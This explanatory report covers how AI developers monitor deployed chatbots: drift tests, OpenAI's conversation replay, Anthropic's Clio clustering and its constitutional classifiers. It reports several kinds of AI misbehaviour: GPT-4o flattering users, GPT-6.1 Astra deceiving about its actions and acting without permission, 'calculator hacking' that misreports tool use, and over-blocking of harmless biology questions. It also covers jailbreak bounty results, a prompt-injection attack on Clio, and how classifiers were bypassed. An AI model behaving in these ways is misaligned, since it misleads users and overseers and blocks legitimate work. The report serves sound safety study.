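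The team tried it on 290 altered copies of five small models, some changed by just one training step. They compared it with Gao and colleagues' test and with a fixed list of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5. The cost is for running one test an hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

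| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Fixed algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on full replies | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. A deployer should therefore expect the model behind its chatbot to change occasionally, with or without an announcement.

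Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the output text. It first searches for prompts where two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can then visibly change the replies. In tests on the same kind of altered models, it performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

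Chatbots that also take actions need another comparison. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools a model chooses. Two observations count as similar only if the model received the same type of request and made the same choice. A shop could use this to notice that its chatbot had started issuing refunds when it used to look up the order, even if the wording of its replies stayed the same.

### Harmless changes and popular faults

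None of these tests would have helped OpenAI much in April 2025. It had retrained GPT-4o deliberately, and a test for any difference would have raised an alarm whether the update was good or bad. An MMD of 0.03 measures how much the replies changed, but not whether they became kinder, shorter or wrong.

The size of the distance can also be a poor guide to how much a change matters. If a new version begins every reply with "Great question!", every later word shifts by two places, and a kernel that compares replies position by position gives a large distance. If the shop's chatbot says "365 days" where it used to say "14 days", only one word differs and the distance hardly changes. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found a moderate link between distance and accuracy, with differences in distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

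The test can also raise an alarm when the model hasn't changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model at reputable providers and attributes them to differences in the software that runs the copies. It also reports that the test usually missed quantization in a smaller model, with power below 20% and often near 5%, which is roughly what chance would produce. This is far below Gao and colleagues' median, so a deployer should try the test on known changes to its own model before relying on it.

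A two-sample test is probably best used as a trigger for slower graded evaluations, which the deployer runs to find out what changed. The two kinds of test are also closely related. If the kernel depends only on whether each reply passes some check, the squared MMD is the squared difference in pass rates. A rise in flattery from 10% to 20% would give a squared MMD of 0.01. With this kernel, the deployer knows what an alarm means but can't detect any other change.

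User satisfaction is an unreliable way to tell good changes from bad ones when a chatbot flatters, because users may like answers that harm them. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a café with no customers. He gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls the plan brave, but might give a thumbs-down to one that goes through the accounts. He loses the money a year later, long after rating the answer. An A/B test that lasts a few days would measure his approval but not his loss, and a larger test would only measure approval more precisely. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That should help in the café case, but it may not help with a user who has come to depend on the praise and stays satisfied for months.

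In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a more careful use of users' feelings. Models search past conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. The company uses mood only to decide where to look and doesn't train the model to improve users' moods, which avoids repeating April's mistake. But this search will tend to miss users who were happy to be flattered.

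### Replaying real conversations

Test authors can't think of everything that users will type. By June 2026 OpenAI had a partial solution, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Other models then search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

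Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures, and made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Where a rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older method, which used a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. Replay's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

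However, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model, did nearly as well. It beat replay in 9 of the 20 categories, and replay was no better overall on the team's main statistical measure. Replay was worth using when a rate had changed, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Even then, its predictions could be badly wrong. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a search, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real service, which engineers can reduce.

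Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave well only for that reason. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests.

Replay might have caught the flattery, because it would have put GPT-4o into real conversations about people's plans and troubles, where the problem occurred. But someone would still have needed to tell the grader to look for flattery, or the search for new faults would have needed to detect it. Replay also tests only one reply at a time. The earlier turns come from the old model, so a test can't show how a user and a flattering chatbot would encourage each other over a long conversation. The team's early experiments with several turns didn't improve the forecasts, but they weren't studying flattery in particular.

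Replaying conversations cannot yet reliably detect rare faults. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Outsiders also lack access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. An independent auditor could use forecasts this accurate, at least for common faults.

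### A model held back in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about its own actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. As with GPT-4o, one quality that users want had improved while another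 got worse.

News organisations described the decision differently. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) treated it as a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later models.

The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise in May 2025 to let bad behaviour block a launch. It was an easier case than GPT-4o, because this time the tests themselves had found the problem. OpenAI was also under pressure. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that scores well on tests but feels wrong to a few testers.

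## Anthropic's Clio and patterns across conversations

OpenAI's replay method judges one reply at a time. Any such check misses some misuse, because each conversation looks ordinary and only the number of similar ones reveals it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and chatbot, found a simple example in 2024, when many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Wanting keywords for your own blog is fine, as a team member explained in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, but these accounts were using the free service to produce spam in bulk.

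Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a more elaborate case. An app studio built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play over 4,700 invented people, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

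Finding such cases requires comparing conversations, and Claude's users send millions of messages a day. In December 2024 Anthropic announced Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), a system that uses Claude models to summarise conversations and group the summaries. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio usually starts with a random sample of conversations. It first extracts attributes, called facets, from each one, such as the language, the number of turns or what the user wanted (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary code can count the turns. For the user's request, a small model reads the conversation and describes it in at most two sentences, such as "The user asked for advice on how to fix a broken dishwasher."

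Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into $k$ clusters. It begins with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle. In effect it looks for clusters $C_j$ with centres $\mu_j$ that make the total squared distance small, where $e_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$:

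$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert e_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, a spammer gains little by rewording each request. A search for identical text would have missed several of the schemes Anthropic found. The company keeps its values of $k$ secret because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without it forming a separate cluster.

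A larger model then writes a short title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. To identify what sets the cluster apart, it reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside. There may be thousands of clusters, so Claude also sorts them into broader categories, merges duplicates, and repeats this until a few dozen categories remain at the top. An analyst can start with these categories and work down to the individual clusters. The team estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

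These steps include privacy checks. Anthropic instructs the summarising model to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. The model that names clusters is also told to omit private details, and an auditing model then scores each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody) and removes those that reveal too much. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditing model produced these scores, so the result depends on the model's accuracy. It judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but Anthropic had made the private ones by adding fictional details to harmless descriptions.

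### Testing Clio on known topics

To test the whole pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, which covered 18 harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. They attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or describing harmful material. Human reviewers also checked 200 real conversations and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out some of the requests in long conversations on several subjects.

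Real misuse is much harder to find than a topic that makes up a twentieth of the test data. If a spam network accounts for 5,000 of the ten million conversations held in a month, a random sample of one million will contain about 500 of them, enough to form a cluster. If the network accounts for only 50, the sample will contain about five, and Clio will place them in a larger cluster of harmless requests. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

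### Spam networks and misfiring classifiers

Besides the keyword accounts, Anthropic used Clio to find a group of accounts that used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude. It removed all of them. It also ran Clio when it didn't know what to expect, such as after the October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it stopped was routine campaign writing, which its rules forbid.

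Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing classifiers for flagging single conversations. A Claude model scored 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and clusters where they differed probably reflected an error in one of them.

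The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because the personal details made the request look like an attempt to track somebody down. They also flagged harmless questions about network security and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

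Some conversations in the cluster may have been acceptable, so the 31% isn't quite a recall figure. The comparison also treats the model's score as correct. Human reviewers ranked 200 conversations in much the same order as the model, which is reassuring, but the comparison can't reveal a kind of harm that both the model and the classifiers miss.

### From a cluster to a ban

Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone. A few authorised employees first read the suspicious conversations and investigate the accounts. This review matters because, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Automatic bans based on a cluster of 1,000 conversations might therefore penalise users for 30 conversations that had nothing to do with the scheme.

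Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators follow up serious cases. They work out what the users were doing and, if they can, who they are, then ban the accounts and use the findings to improve detection. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers a large extortion operation and a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

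A gentler measure is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests an account can make in an hour or a day. It slows down bulk abuse without anyone having to judge the content of the requests, but it works less well when someone spreads them over many accounts. In its 2026 report, Anthropic accuses operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's own models, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that peak, each account averaged fewer than 860 exchanges a day, which a busy team of programmers using Claude might also reach, so a limit strict enough to stop the operation could also stop the team.

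Bans have the same weakness. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. Another operator, whose platform gave researchers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve covert access to Claude, was back within days of a ban in May 2026. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban them together. It can also make users prove their identity, which makes new accounts harder to open but deprives honest users of anonymity.

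The same platform sent some of its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which keeps no copy of the content. Businesses have good reasons to want this, but it leaves no record of those conversations to cluster.

### Counting rare conversations

A developer that finds a pattern will want to know how common it is. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15%, with some overlap, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported the suicide figure as more than a million people.

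OpenAI warned that with such rare events, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a great deal, because false alarms can make up much of what a detector counts. Let $p$ be the true rate. The detector's sensitivity $Se$ is another name for its recall, and its specificity $Sp$ is one minus its false-positive rate. The share of conversations it flags, $q$, consists of the real cases it catches and the normal ones it flags by mistake:

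$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Suppose a detector flags 0.3% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 90%. The true rate then depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 normal conversations | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 50 | 0.28% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.22% |
| 99.8% | 200 | 0.11% |
| 99.7% | 300 | 0% |

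In the last row, every flag is a false alarm, even though all four detectors would appear highly accurate. An error in sensitivity affects the estimate less. At a specificity of 99.9%, a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 0.22% to 0.25%.

Finding out which row a detector belongs in takes a lot of work. If reviewers collect 10,000 normal conversations and the detector flags ten of them, its specificity is about 99.9%. But the count could easily have been four or sixteen by chance, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

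Reading flagged conversations is usually more efficient. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and confirm 667, then about 0.2% of all conversations are real cases that the detector caught. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 0.22% again, this time with a margin of only about 0.01 percentage points. That margin holds only if the sensitivity is known. If the detector catches only half of the cases, the true rate is 0.4%, and reviewers can't discover this by reading flagged conversations alone.

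Both methods also depend on reviewers being able to recognise a real case. OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. It is probably no easier to decide from a few messages whether a stranger is manic.

Counting users instead of conversations makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one normal conversation in a thousand, and the operator counts a user after a single flag. Someone who has ten normal conversations in a week then has about a 1% chance of being counted by mistake, more than six times OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. OpenAI's detector must do much better than that, or the company must have corrected for the errors, but its post included neither error rates nor margins of error. The figures are probably best read as rough orders of magnitude. A later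 rise or fall could come from a change in the detector, and OpenAI warned that future measurements might not be comparable.

### The privacy objection and the reply

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would be unhappy to learn that the company sorts those conversations by topic. Anthropic responds in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that research with Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and concerns only broad patterns. Tamkin and colleagues add that having people read conversations instead would be slower and more intrusive, and that publishing the method is better than using it in secret.

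These assurances don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio for safety work. It then switches off the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic says it needs this to act against people who break its rules, and that only a small number of employees have access. This is reasonable, since it can't ban users without identifying their accounts. But classifiers also flag innocent people by mistake, and an employee may end up reading a job-seeker's CV.

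Another objection is that Clio's cluster descriptions can leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real conversations from a public collection. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of diseases the target might have. The attacker added conversations containing prompt injections aimed at Clio's models. In up to 65% of cases, the attacker could work out the target's medical history from the cluster descriptions, with almost no wrong answers. Clio's auditing model failed to detect major leaks. The attack worked on fewer targets when Clio processed more conversations.

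Anthropic gave the team its view of the attack's feasibility, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It has also begun to let outsiders use the system. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, three institutions ran studies with it in the spring of 2026, and the company published the aggregate results. It also commissioned a privacy audit, in which the testers couldn't identify any users.

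Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out the attacker they worry about most, an outside researcher (or a friend of one) who plants conversations before a study begins. Neither side has shown how likely a leak is on the live service. But Anthropic now publishes cluster descriptions, so an attacker can read them without inside access, and an audit ought to include this kind of attacker.

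The researchers would prefer a formal privacy guarantee. One kind, differential privacy, sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to free-text descriptions, but Annamalai and colleagues point to a similar system, URANIA, that offers formal guarantees. Such a guarantee could protect people whose conversations end up in research, but it wouldn't suit the safety runs, because their purpose is to find particular accounts.

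## Anthropic's classifiers for questions and answers

Clio finds patterns only after conversations have taken place, which is too late for some requests. If a chatbot gives one person workable instructions for a chemical weapon, that person still has them after the account is banned. For such harms, Anthropic runs classifiers that check questions and answers during the conversation and can stop a reply partway through.

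The company calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a written list of rules, the constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. They reasoned that an untrained person who wants to build a weapon needs detailed, reliable help with many steps, so a trick that works on one question is of limited use.

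### From written rules to training data

The constitution lists in plain English the kinds of content the chatbot may and may not produce. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, gives a shorter example in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The list of allowed content is meant to limit false alarms, since without it a classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemicals as suspicious.

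Training a classifier takes many labelled examples, and a language model writes these too. A version of Claude without safety training writes questions for every category in the constitution, and then writes answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The team then produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent further attacks, and adds harmless questions collected from contractors.

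This method lets the team respond quickly to a new threat by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining. However, the invented questions may not resemble what real users type, and Anthropic's researchers have since said that more realistic training data could improve the classifiers.

### Stopping a reply partway

The first version had two classifiers, both language models that the team had retrained for the task. The input classifier read everything the user had sent and could block it before the chatbot answered. It also looked for attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, since the output classifier saw only the reply and couldn't decipher a coded one.

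The output classifier has to work while the chatbot is writing, because users expect to see a reply appear word by word. After each token it estimates whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and if the estimate crosses a threshold, the server stops the reply. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

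Here $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if not, and $t_{1:T'}$ is its first $T'$ tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows when the classifier is confidently wrong. The sum runs over every possible stopping point, so the classifier has to judge from the opening words whether the whole reply will be harmful. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. The team keeps it to stabilize training.

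If the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates for a reply run 0.02, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.85, the server stops the reply at the fourth token, even if the fifth estimate would have fallen back to 0.10. One false spike is therefore enough to cut off a harmless answer. To discourage such spikes, the team gradually shifted the training from penalising each estimate separately to penalising the highest estimate so far.

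The classifiers' protection also depends on the surrounding software. During testing, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the team then found a bug in its own deployment that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged a response.

### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, but the estimate is rough, so Sharma and colleagues claim only "over 3,000". Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's, the best participant got six, using several different jailbreaks.

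The paper uses that result to estimate how much help an attacker would get with a long process. If each step succeeds with a probability of 60%, a ten-step process succeeds only $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of the time. The team offers this only as an illustration. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and a patient attacker could retry a failed step.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that refuses this much should block most attacks, but it was too strict to deploy. The team therefore built a second version from smaller models, with a much longer list of allowed content. In automated tests with model-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% of attempts succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

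In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the team found about 19 extra refusals, an increase that isn't statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If that rate is right, a million conversations would bring 3,800 extra refusals, nearly all affecting innocent people, because so few users ask about weapons.

Anthropic then invited the public to try to get a version of Claude guarded by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The test ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a near-universal one. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

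The company pointed out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also did not intervene during the week, whereas on its live service it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers. Both points are fair, although the second helps only against attackers who trigger the classifiers often enough to attract attention. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, notes in its survey of such safeguards that Anthropic deployed the classifiers in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

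### Judging the whole exchange

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers had got past the two separate classifiers with attacks in which neither the question nor the answer looked harmful on its own. These attacks also made the model's answers worse. On a set of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The team worried about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that somebody could find one that does less damage to the answers.

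Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the question first, then checks it together with the reply as the chatbot writes. To compare the two designs, the team again paid people to attack them. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by more than half. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute because a larger model now had to process every reply.

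### A cheap check before a costly one

To reduce computation, the team put a lightweight classifier in front of the more computationally demanding one. In this design, called a cascade, the first classifier screens every exchange and passes on only those that need a closer look. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a quick first check eliminated the great majority of negatives.

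If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost $C$ and the overall recall $R$ are

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2\qquad\qquad R=r_1\,r_2$$

where $r_1$ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage passes on and $r_2$ is the share of those that the second stage then catches.

In an invented example, a chatbot has a million exchanges, of which 200 are harmful. The expensive classifier costs a tenth of a cent per exchange and catches 90% of the harmful ones it reads. The cheap one costs a hundredth as much. If it passes on 2% of the traffic, the expensive classifier reads 20,000 exchanges and costs $20 instead of $1,000. The operator can choose other thresholds:

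| Share passed on | Harmful exchanges passed on | Harmful exchanges caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 160 | 144 | $15 |
| 2% | 190 | 171 | $30 |
| 10% | 198 | 178 | $110 |
| No first stage | 200 | 180 | $1,000 |

At 2%, the operator saves 97% of the money and catches nine fewer harmful exchanges. Even a better second stage could not catch the ten that the first stage missed, because it never receives them. The actual loss may be smaller than nine if the two classifiers tend to miss the same cases. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a study of cheap filters, describes the same trade-off, in which passing on more cases costs more but misses fewer.

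The first stage can be overly sensitive because a false alarm only sends the exchange to a more accurate second stage, without the user noticing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager. OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-5, in which a fast classifier picked out anything related to biology and a reasoning model then decided whether the user could see the reply. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a topic.

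In Anthropic's first cascade, a language model screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to a second classifier about three times its size. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Passing on fewer exchanges would have saved very little, so the first stage itself had to use less compute.

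The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe on Claude's activations, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, so the system uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run that classifier on every exchange, an eighth of what the previous version used. For the exchanges passed on, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the second classifier's (45%). Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so combining them was more accurate than using either alone.

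### Cheaper, and probably stronger

The team tried the final version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It compares with the earlier designs as follows:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
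| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% that the 2025 version added to the cost of the model it guarded.

How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But when the team measured the older design again for the new paper, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Still, 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, and the second stage clears about 99% of what the probe passes on.

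The security result rests on a small number of discovered vulnerabilities. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four. If the new system were no better than the old one, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The attempts also weren't independent, and the bounties, questions and guarded models changed between rounds. The new system is probably stronger, but the table makes that look more certain than it is.

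Nobody found a universal jailbreak in this last round, or for the two-stage cascade in the paid programme. However, according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the programme did find one for the cascade. They needed a lot of effort and automated tools, which a well-funded attacker would also have.

### When another model answers

A refusal is a blunt response to a request that is probably innocent. For its most capable models of 2026, Anthropic often has a weaker model answer instead. This makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that only the strongest model has. An innocent user still gets a decent answer, and a malicious one gets nothing the weaker model wouldn't have provided.

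Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, along with everything else the model reads, including files and search results. Text the user didn't write can therefore trigger them. Flagged requests about biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. Users who turn off automatic switching can edit a flagged message and try again.

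The rules vary with the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 has no fallback for biology questions, whereas the more capable Opus 5.5 passes risky ones to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract either model's private reasoning, without switching to another model, because competitors can use that reasoning to train their own systems.

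According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a deployer that rents one of these models must turn on switching to a fallback model, which is off by default. Until then, when the model's response is refused, the deployer's server receives a successful response that may contain no text, with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A monitor that counts only server errors would miss these refusals, even when customers see a blank reply.

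If the deployer turns on switching, a classifier can interrupt a reply partway through, and the second model will continue from the text already on the screen. Later messages in the conversation then usually go straight to the second model for about an hour. A deployer that tests its chatbot for drift should therefore log which model wrote each reply, or it may mistake a switch between models for a model update.

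Anthropic also charges for some refusals, even when the model has written nothing, to make large-scale attacks on the classifiers more expensive. It does this only in categories where it measures few false alarms, but innocent users who trigger a false alarm in those categories are also charged.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and withdrew it three days later because of a reported bypass of its safeguards. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, states that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

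Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

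Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor, but outsiders can check its claim about other models. The 99% figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about. The new classifier also flagged more coding requests that were harmless, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* pointed out that users had already found the model too restrictive.

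Some of those false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only material that wouldn't do much damage. Anthropic believes this happened in the Amazon case. The margin for Fable 5 was wider than for any earlier model, so more requests from honest users were blocked.

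### Blocked work and missed attacks

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost every question about biology, which made the model especially restrictive for biologists. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model.

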